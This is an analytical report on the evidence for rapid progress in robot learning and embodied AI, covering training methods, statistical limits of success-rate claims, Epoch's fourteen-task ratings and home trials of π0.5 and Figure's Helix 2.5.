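# Progress in robotics and embodied AI over the next five years: the evidence for rapid advance

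## What counts as progress in robotics

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists a robot's parts: sensors, motors or other actuators, a body, a power source, and a control system that turns sensor readings into commands. Many robots, such as early robot vacuum cleaners, contain no AI, and a surgical robot that a surgeon steers by hand doesn't need it. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. Most recent work on it concerns controllers that learn from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

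The forecasts cover December 2026 to the end of 2031. Optimists expect larger and more varied training data to keep raising performance, as it did for language models, until robots do a wide range of factory work and housework within that period. Sceptics expect patchier progress. Zhang and Deng (2026) argue in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that scale alone cannot explain why robots trained on over a million recorded attempts still fail at things a child learns in a few years with one body. Other sceptics reason from a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to forecast a new one, and self-driving cars are the obvious candidate.

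### How a robot learns a task

A policy is a trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Some policies are for manipulation, which means handling objects, as in grasping, folding, inserting and assembling. Others are for locomotion, which means moving the robot's own body, as in walking and balancing.

Most manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person controls the robot at a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the model until the same images produce roughly the same commands. This method, called behaviour cloning, can teach delicate two-handed tasks from hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study. The study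 also calls single-task policies brittle. One cause is that a slight error moves the gripper somewhere the demonstrator never went, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors build up.

Researchers mostly train locomotion policies with reinforcement learning. The policy tries movements, a scoring rule rewards results such as staying upright and moving forward, and training makes the rewarded movements more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, many of which end in falls, so researchers usually run them in a physics simulator.

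The drawback of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained or tested in simulation runs on a real robot. A simulator uses values for friction, mass and contact that differ from the real ones. Engineers often respond by varying these values. Zhang and Deng describe training in which friction, delays and motor strength change from one episode to the next, so that the policy cannot rely on any single setting. According to the website Understanding Robots, the gap is worst for complicated manipulation, which is hard to put into code. Simulations can also misrepresent how people behave. The site reports that Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where workers always walked to the nearest machine. Real workers did not, and the company's algorithms performed very differently. Real-world performance is occasionally better, as when the TRI LBM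 Team measured higher success on real hardware than in simulation for two tasks, turning a mug upright and placing a kiwi fruit.

Newer policies usually train in two stages. Pretraining uses broad data from many tasks and often many robots, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller set for one task. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data and then fine-tuned on 5 to more than 100 hours per task. They explain that a policy trained only on polished demonstrations never learns to recover from mistakes, because those demonstrations contain few. The messier pretraining data includes recoveries. Pretraining can also greatly reduce the amount of task-specific data needed. When the TRI LBM Team taught a robot to set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat one trained from scratch on all of them.

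Two designs dominate. A vision-language-action model starts from a model already trained on images and text, which is then trained further to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A world-action model starts from a video model and predicts what will happen next together with the robot's movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes the most direct version, "imagine-then-execute", in which a video model generates pictures of the task going well and a second model infers the movements that would produce them. If the pictures are wrong, the movements will be too. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares the two designs and finds that pretraining on images and text gives a better grasp of instructions and object names, while pretraining on video gives a better model of how things move but requires more computation.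 The designs are starting to overlap. A growing number of vision-language-action models also predict future observations, though only two of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare do so.

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot without robot-specific training. It does this through a harness, the software that connects the model to the robot and determines which commands the model can give.

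### From camera image to motor command

The system that Black and colleagues built shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the instruction is to put a mug in a bin.

The policy receives images from two or three cameras, along with the instruction and the current joint angles. On a desktop graphics card, encoding three images takes 14 milliseconds and processing the whole observation takes another 32. The model then refines random noise into a "chunk" of 50 future actions. This takes ten passes and 27 milliseconds, bringing the total to 73 milliseconds. On most of the team's robots, which run at 50 actions a second, the chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes the first 25 actions, which takes half a second, and then repeats the cycle with new images.

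Each action is a set of target positions for the joints and does not specify force. A conventional control loop beneath the policy, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, compares each joint's target with its measured position and velocity to set the motor's torque. Zhang and Deng point out two weaknesses. First, no new image affects the movement while a chunk is running, so if the mug slides, the arm carries on to where the mug was. Second, the control loop cannot distinguish an obstacle from contact the task requires, so it pushes harder as the error grows, until something gives way or a safety limit trips.

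Engineers can have the robot take new images more often. The humanoid controller in *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 actions but executes only 8 before taking a new image. Engineers can also remove the pauses between chunks of actions by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. With either method, computing time still limits how quickly a robot can react, and a bigger model tends to need more time.

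### Six claims inside "rapid advance"

A claim that robots are advancing rapidly can mean that they do more tasks, or that they transfer better, performing well on objects, places or tasks absent from their training data. It can also mean that they do the same tasks more reliably, faster or at lower cost, or that deployment is wider, with more robots doing real work. These measures often improve together, but one can improve without the others.

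The most visible gap is between reliability in familiar conditions and transfer to new ones. Kadam and Parsa report that two policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. Developers often describe tests of transfer as "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no further training on the place or objects involved. The task itself may still be thoroughly familiar. If a robot trained on thousands of shirt-folding demonstrations folds shirts in an unfamiliar house, the test is zero-shot only with respect to the house.

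A policy can also succeed as often as a person but take several times as long, which may be fine in a home at night but useless on an assembly line. Cost and deployment depend on much besides the policy, including hardware prices, wages and safety rules. Human help also affects both, since a company can deploy many robots with mediocre policies if remote operators take over whenever a robot gets stuck. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, therefore treat autonomy, the extent to which a robot works without human help, as a separate dimension.

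Progress in software can be conveniently summarized by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Understanding Robots* observed in autumn 2026 that robotics has no comparable measure, and that perhaps nobody knows how fast general robot ability is rising.

### Kinds of evidence

The available evidence differs a good deal in strength. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

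| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The robot made these movements at least once | Failed takes, true speed, hidden teleoperation |
| Uncut video | One complete run at real speed | How many runs failed; whether a person was steering |
| Developer's own trial | A success rate under stated conditions | Whether the developer chose easy tasks or scored generously |
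| Independent benchmark | How policies compare under the same conditions | Tasks outside a small test set; tuning to the test |
| Pilot (real work of limited scope) | The robot copes with a real site | How much staff help it needs; whether the customer will pay for more |
| Production deployment (sustained commercial use that meets the site's quality and safety standards) | Reliability, speed and cost good enough for that job | Any other job |

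This order suits claims about reliability and cost much better than claims about transfer. A robot's year of loading the same part in production gives no evidence about how it would handle a different part, whereas a modest benchmark with unfamiliar objects does.

Developers' own trials vary most in quality. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the attempt a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed success criteria in advance, matching the starting positions of objects, and not telling evaluators which policy is running. The TRI LBM Team worked this way and ran 50 real-world attempts for each task, policy and test condition. Its results are therefore stronger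 evidence than most benchmarks, even though the developer ran the test.

What the score counts also matters. A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. A partial-credit score also counts milestones, so it can be much higher. One policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the task by getting it onto a plate in only 4.

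There are still few independent tests of real robots because testing is slow. A person usually has to reset the scene after every run, and Understanding Robots reports that one startup needed a day and a half for 160 trials on six robots. The site found almost no independent evaluation of the leading American companies' models. The public record for those companies is mostly videos and blog posts, which are among the weaker kinds of evidence in the table.

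### The confidence interval on a success rate

Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 trials, or 90%. Its long-run success rate may be different, because 70 trials are only a sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that rate, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson method computes the range directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which 63 or more successes in 70 trials would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 63 or fewer would be equally rare. For this example, which comes from an NVIDIA blog post on robot testing, the interval runs from about 80.5% to 95.9%. That is vague for a buyer, who cares more about failures than successes, because the robot may fail anywhere from once in 5 attempts to once in 24. With 1,030 trials at the same 90% success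 rate, the interval shrinks to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

Many published robot results rest on 10 or 20 trials per task. For nine successes in 10 trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower limit of 83.2% by the similar Clopper-Pearson method. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate requires about 356 trials of each. Small differences on a leaderboard deserve little weight unless the trial counts are large.

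The interval assumes independent trials under unchanging conditions, and robot tests often break that assumption. When a robot works through a continuous shift, each job starts from the state the last one left, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating each whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts objects rather than attempts. Seventy trials with seven new mugs are closer to a sample of seven than of seventy.

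A confidence interval for a policy's success rate applies only to the conditions in which the policy was tested. A shirt-folding policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, it succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions. The Clopper-Pearson intervals, roughly 41% to 85% and 0% to 37%, do not overlap.

### How errors compound over a long task

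Most useful tasks have many steps. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the success rate drops below half at 69 steps. A robot needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step to complete a 20-step task 90% of the time.

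That last figure is hard to reach and hard to verify. To put the lower limit of a Clopper-Pearson interval at 99.5%, a robot must attempt a step 736 times without failing. Testing one step this way would take about a week at the pace of the startup with six robots.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. In *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), a two-armed robot inserted at least one gear in 95% of 20 trials, at least two in 75% and all three in 40%. If each insertion had independently succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would have inserted all three in about 86% of trials. That gap is too large to be explained by chance alone, even with only 20 trials. Perhaps the later gears were harder to fit, or an imperfect first insertion interfered with the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the general problem that skills which work reliably alone often fail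 in sequence, because one skill can leave the scene in a state from which the next cannot proceed.

Retries, however, can raise the success rate of a long task even if the underlying skill doesn't improve. Suppose a robot succeeds at each step 90% of the time, always detects a failure, and can then try once more. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, so its success rate is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. The success rate for a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%.

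Much depends on how reliably a robot's failures are detected. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) models a robot that succeeds in 85% of attempts at each step and can retry up to five times when a checker reports a failure. Without any checking, the robot completes a 20-step task about 4% of the time. With a perfect checker, it almost always succeeds. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, it succeeds about two-thirds of the time, because the checker sometimes passes a failed step as done.

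Each retry in the model is also independent of earlier attempts, which is optimistic, because a policy that missed the mug by misjudging the distance may well misjudge it again. Changing something between attempts helps. In *AEROS* (2026), which set one step to fail half the time, the task succeeded in 49 of 100 trials without retries, in 79 with one retry, and in all 100 when the robot could also reset its alignment and plan again. Some failures rule out another attempt unless a person steps in, such as when the robot breaks the mug or knocks it out of reach.

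## Fourteen robot tasks assessed in February 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assesses how well the best available robot could do each of fourteen tasks without human control. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, published the study on 10 February 2026. Five of the tasks are industrial, six are household chores and three involve navigation. The study assesses reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new objects and places. It excludes robots that follow a script or that a person steers, which rules out most of the industrial robots now in use.

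Each task received one of five ratings. "Early research stage" means developers have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings. "Significant limits in lab" means individual skills work, but only under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings. The top two ratings are pilot deployment and production deployment.

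| Rating | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items | none | Maneuver underwater |
| Pilot deployment | none | none | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Validated in lab | Sort packages on a conveyor | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | none |
| Significant limits in lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | none |
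| Early research stage | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | none |

All three navigation tasks were already in real use. Warehouse picking was the only one of the eleven object-handling tasks rated above the lab levels.

### Four tasks, from production to early research

The picking task requires a robot to move soft, rigid and fragile items to a new container or conveyor with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that works in a zone without people, picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and requests human help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Stretch also has limited mobility, and an employee has to bring it to each container.

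Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026), the Stretch fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week for customers including DHL, Gap and Maersk. That would mean 8,000 failures a week at 99% reliability and 800 at 99.9%. The company's box count is good evidence of sustained commercial use, but it doesn't show which rate is right.

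For laundry, the robot has to fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters well enough to satisfy an average person, and may take up to ten times as long as a person would. The strongest evidence came from Dyna Robotics, whose DYNA-1 policy folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate and at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so the 60% figure implies that a person takes about a minute, which seems slow.

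Dyna also reported folding over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months in a commercial deployment at Monster Laundry, with 99% passing quality checks. A single robot working around the clock at the napkin-folding pace would have folded about 76,000, so Dyna must have used several robots or a much faster policy.

Dyna had not shown commercially that its robots could fold varied items. Napkins and towels are flat and uniform, unlike clothes. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the π0 policy, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. One of the company's policies folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, which is some evidence of transfer.

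In the PC task, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a standard desktop case with the components already mounted, and the computer must then boot. Nobody had attempted this, but robots had done easier versions. One running Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel. Another inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, which is harder because the cables twist and sag. All of these sockets were easy to reach, whereas inside a PC case the robot must fit its hand into a cramped space, work with a poor view and route each cable through narrow gaps.

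Robots were even further from assembling furniture. In this task, the robot must build something comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table without having trained on that piece of furniture. The robot is allowed up to four times as long as a person would take, and the furniture must be sturdy enough for normal use. The closest demonstration that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that held shelf planks in position while a person drove all the screws. It handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

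### Controlled settings, forgiving tasks and transfer

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or where small errors do little harm. A robot 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but a gripper 10 centimetres off misses the glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces to manage, and policies trained in simulation transfer to it more reliably. Warehouse picking tolerates less error than navigation, but the owner can design the building around the robot and keep it that way. Robots in homes also need precision, and their surroundings keep changing.

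Transfer would let a robot cope with such changes, but the study found that developers rarely tested it. Most demonstrations used a policy fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Laundry and bedroom tidying were the main exceptions among the household tasks. The lack of testing hardly matters for some jobs, such as warehouse work, where a robot can keep handling the same kinds of goods in the same way, but it matters a great deal for precise insertion. Skild AI, another robotics company, showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case. A purpose-built machine would do that one job better, so the robot's skill is valuable only if it extends to other objects.

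The study is less convincing on speed. It argues that speed is not the main bottleneck, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but it also reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours does between two and seven hours of human work, less than one worker does in an eight-hour shift. That matters less in a home than in a warehouse, where such a robot would have to be cheap.

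### Weak points in the ratings

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the robots. The reliability figure for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists, not a count of attempts. For underwater robots, the reliability of "well above 99%" is an inference from several organisations having used them for years. The 95% accuracy for package sorting is a claim by the humanoid maker Figure, supported by an hour of uncut video that the company chose.

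Experts can also be too pessimistic. The study quotes the creator of the Robot Olympics, a set of manipulation challenges, on how hard it is to turn a key without force sensing. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with only cameras and simple grippers could do. The robots still needed hundreds of demonstrations per task.

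Some ratings depend heavily on how a task is defined. Dyna's towel folding was a commercial service, but laundry was rated only "validated in lab" because the task includes many other items. Stretch handles only boxes, yet it contributed to a production rating for a task that covers items "of varying fragility and weight". The evidence that robots could handle this variety came mostly from Vulcan, which, according to the assessment, was officially in beta a year earlier.

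The furniture rating also leaves out an older result. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly* describes a system at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that assembled the frame of an IKEA Stefan chair using mostly off-the-shelf arms and sensors. It took about 20 minutes, according to Axios' *Robot builds IKEA chair, almost autonomously* (2018). The system did much more than hold planks, though it would probably fail the requirement to build unfamiliar furniture, because it relied on perception and planning that engineers had designed for the job.

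These problems could easily make a rating wrong by one level, but they are not nearly large enough to explain the four-level gap between picking and furniture assembly.

### Furniture and cables since February

Furniture assembly now deserves a rating of "significant limits in lab", one level higher than before. In *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot built a full-size IKEA IVAR chair in 6 of 15 trials. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate is about 16% to 68%. The task was severely constrained. Magnets in the screw holes replaced the screws, so a part a centimetre out of place could still snap into position. Each part also started within 3 centimetres and 5 degrees of a standard position.

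The robot had trained on 100 demonstrations of the same chair, and there was no sign that it could learn the skill without such training. In simulation, π0.5, the policy that Ma and colleagues started from, never completed any of their three pieces of furniture until they fine-tuned it.

Other work addresses some of what the chair experiment left out. NVIDIA describes a robot running Skild AI's software that installs a busbar (a metal bar that carries current) in a server and fastens 16 screws. NVIDIA and Skild AI are deploying this system with the manufacturer Foxconn.

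AI systems have also become better at reading assembly instructions. In March 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) reported that GPT-4o missed nearly half of the necessary connections between parts, even with the complete IKEA manual. By September, a general-purpose agent called Astra could assemble virtual IKEA chairs and tables from the original manual pages with a 75% success rate, according to *AssemblyWorld* (2026). The two scores measure different things, and GPT-4o was already an old model in March, so the comparison exaggerates the pace of progress. Even so, planning no longer looks like the main obstacle. A single robot still has to read the manual, handle the parts and drive the screws for a piece of furniture it has never seen.

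The PC rating should stay where it is, although cable insertion has become much faster. The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026) gives a success rate above 99.5% and a cycle time of 2.54 seconds for plugging in wires at a car-parts supplier. The plugs were flexible and the targets moved along a live conveyor. Humanoid.guide's *Sanctuary AI deploys its Physical AI on industrial robots* reports 313 insertions over 40 minutes. At 2.54 seconds each, those insertions would take about 13 minutes, so the robot spent most of the session on something else, perhaps waiting for parts.

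A success rate above 99.5% in 313 trials means at most one failure. With one failure, the lower limit of the 95% interval is about 98.2%. Business Today's *Samsung's first humanoid robot is almost here* reports that Kris Hauser, who heads a robotics laboratory at Samsung, puts the requirement in some factories at around 99.99%. To raise the lower limit to 99.99%, Sanctuary's robot would need to make about 37,000 insertions in a row without a failure, which would take 26 hours of uninterrupted work at its stated cycle time.

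Other cable tests leave out different parts of the job. Kernbach and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, report over 90% success across five connector shapes, but the robot started with the plug already in its grip, and they counted an insertion as successful at 80% of full depth. In the *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), each connector hangs within 5 centimetres of its socket before the robot reaches for it.

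Finding the socket can be much of the difficulty in plugging in a cable. One entrant in a 2026 contest to plug in a fibre-optic cable (panav, *Intrinsic AI Challenge*) scored 286 out of 300 when the software received the exact positions of the parts, but found the real-world evaluation far harder.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to work inside a PC, with robots that seat graphics cards in motherboards. AI coding agents write and refine the robot's policy through repeated trials on real hardware. The headline success rate of 99% is for other tasks, such as placing pins and cutting a zip tie, and it allows up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only 40% of the time on each try would reach 99% under that rule. The automatic resets also put the robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as just before a card enters its slot.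 None of these robots has routed cables through a closed-in case and booted the computer.

### Cooking, kitchens and laundry since February

Cooking also moves up to "significant limits in lab". It was rated low in February because the robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and nobody had tried this. In August, Skild AI's *Introducing S1* described a policy that attempts an unfamiliar task after watching one video of it, with no further training. Its examples include cooking a pancake and making pour-over coffee, in runs of up to ten minutes.

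S1's success rate on unfamiliar tasks averaged 66% per step, against 9% for a comparable policy that received written instructions. People stepped in after failures so that later steps could go ahead. If steps were independent and the robot had no help or retries, it would complete a ten-step recipe less than 2% of the time. S1 often retries, so its real completion rate is probably higher, but the published figure doesn't measure how often it would make a pancake unaided.

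Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a more modest example, in which a robot was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot completed part of it after several false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used such coaching to fine-tune a second policy that gives the step-by-step instructions, so the robot could work without the coach. The robot has also peeled vegetables, whereas in some of the cooking demonstrations from before February people had already peeled and cut everything. Making the BLT, pasta dish and salad in the February test is still some way off.

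Kitchen cleaning is still rated "significant limits in lab". The task combines loading a dishwasher, cleaning and storing other items, and wiping surfaces, and as of February robots had done these only partially or separately. Since then, Physical Intelligence has reported multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in places that were not in the training data. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a small humanoid. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen, collected coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk and juice.

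The transfer is impressive, but the robot is tidying, not cleaning. The researchers have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still while Astra computes, and its finger motors overheat during long use.

The case for promoting laundry to pilot deployment is stronger. Later in February, Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics reported on a robot at a working business, Sea Breeze Cleaners. It ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The robot still needed nearly five minutes of human help per hour, and the 92% figure doesn't measure how well it folds.

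As recently as December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) counted folding a towel among the trickiest tasks that robots are learning. But production deployment is a fair rating for towels alone, given Dyna's work for ten commercial clients.

The evidence is weaker for mixed clothing in ordinary homes. The best evidence of transfer is that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of industrial arms for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Human operators with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience did about as well on their first try with those arms. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 policy completed 56% of home trials that included towel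 folding and bed-making.

Developers are thus testing transfer more often than they were in February, but commercial users still mostly rely on fine-tuning. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own data and adapt the company's latest policies to each application. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* needed only about one hour of robot data for each result the company published. A factory can easily spare an hour for a job that will run for months, but a household would need to spend one on every new chore.

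## Housework in thirty unfamiliar homes

Beds and towels vary from one home to the next in height and thickness, and a toy can end up under any piece of furniture. A household robot would be very hard to sell if the company had to collect training data in each customer's home, so developers have begun to test whether a policy trained in some homes works in others.

### π0.5 and its hundred homes

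In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a Physical Intelligence policy on data that included about 400 hours of two-armed, wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. They tested it in three homes absent from the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and most chores took two to five minutes. Given an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", the policy first generates the next step as text, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements to carry it out.

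The robots succeeded fairly consistently, but the test was small and the scoring lenient. The team ran 10 trials of each task in each home and gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues measured how much the variety of homes mattered. They trained versions of the policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Every version was trained on the same number of distinct data samples, so a better score had to come from variety, not quantity. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms themselves, so working in an unfamiliar room was hardly a handicap for these chores.

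The wheeled robots supplied only a small part of the training data. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and images and text from the web. To find out which sources mattered, the team ran ablations, which means retraining the policy with one source left out each time. Physical Intelligence gives the results of a test in which the robot had to pick out a named object and put it away:

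| Training data | Chose the right object (unfamiliar categories) | Put it in the right place (familiar categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94% | 83% |
| Without web data | 80% | 82% |
| Without laboratory data from various robots | 67% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary arms in other homes | 33% | 57% |

Data from the stationary arms mattered most. These arms are lighter than the wheeled robots, so the team could take them to a wider range of homes. Web data made no significant difference to how well the robot did whole chores, but it helped the robot recognise kinds of object that were missing from the robot data. The smaller gaps in the table deserve little weight, because the full policy chose the right object more often in unfamiliar categories (94%) than in familiar ones (86%), which is probably noise.

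### Figure's trial of Helix 2.5

In September 2026, Figure published a larger and much stricter test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Helix 2.5 policy attempt three chores there, 140 times each. The robot had to walk around the furniture as well as handle objects.

Figure fixed the scoring rules beforehand, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket. To fold towels, it had to bring each towel's four corners within about an inch of each other and put all four towels in a basket. To make a bed, it had to move both pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and spread the duvet smoothly.

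The robot got no partial credit. If it folded a towel but failed to put the towel in the basket, the whole attempt failed. An attempt also failed if the robot ran out of time or a person stepped in for safety. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables and rumpled the towels and bedding, without following a fixed arrangement.

Figure ran the same test on a second policy with the same architecture, task-specific data and training settings, but without Helix 2.5's initial training on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. This was the only difference between the two policies, and the evaluation was blind. The counts come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), which copied them from Figure's chart. The intervals here are 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals.

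| Chore | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Interval | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 13 to 15 toys | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32% to 49% | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold four towels | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% to 70% | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make a bed | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59% to 75% | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52% to 61% | 35 of 420 (8%) |

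Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. With either number, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and pretraining must have caused it because the two policies differed in nothing else.

The comparison is weaker evidence on whether human behaviour is the best thing to pretrain on, because the second policy started from random weights. Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, was a vision-language-action model, like many current policies, and a comparison with such a model would probably have shown a smaller gain.

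The trial is also hard to compare with π0.5's. A robot that usually got 13 of 14 toys into the basket would score about 93% under partial credit and close to zero under Figure's rules. The two trials therefore can't show how much home robots improved between 2025 and 2026, though the later one is much better evidence of which tasks a robot can finish.

### What was new to the robot

Figure calls the trial zero-shot for both the homes and the objects. The company collected no data in the 30 homes. It set aside the test toys, towels and bedding in advance, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the task-specific data. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. One fixed version of the policy did each chore in all 30 homes, and Figure didn't use results from the trial to choose that version.

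Figure had already fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three chores on data from other places, so the trial gives no evidence that the robot could do a fourth on request.

The pretraining data could also have contained a lot of relevant material. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that no test task accounted for more than 1.90% of it, but also that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's collection would be almost 1,000 hours, more than twice the wheeled-robot data behind π0.5.

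The homes may have been easier than those of real customers. A reporter for the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 wrote in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. A family's home would also have clutter, and perhaps a child or a dog.

### The numbers behind 56%

The interval of 52% to 61% is calculated as if the 420 attempts were independent, but they weren't, because Figure made an average of 14 in each home. A slippery floor or a bed jammed against a wall affects every attempt in that home, so a second attempt in the same home adds less information than an attempt in a new one.

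The usual correction multiplies the variance of the overall success rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per home and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if attempts in the same home are no more alike than attempts in different homes, and 1 if every attempt in a home has the same result. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.3, so the 420 attempts are equivalent to about 183 independent ones and the interval widens to about 49% to 64%. If ρ is 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 86, and the interval widens to about 46% to 67%.

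Estimating ρ would require results for each home, but ρ can't be close to 1, because 极客公园 reports that the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. If every attempt in a home had the same result, about 13 of the homes would have had no successes. The correction hardly affects the comparison between the two policies, but it means the success rate across similar homes could easily be below half.

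If success with each toy is independent, collecting all 14 in 40% of tidying attempts requires a success rate of about 94% per toy. The rate for the policy without pretraining would be about 81%. On this assumption, pretraining cut the failure rate per toy by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%, which raised the success rate for the whole chore eightfold.

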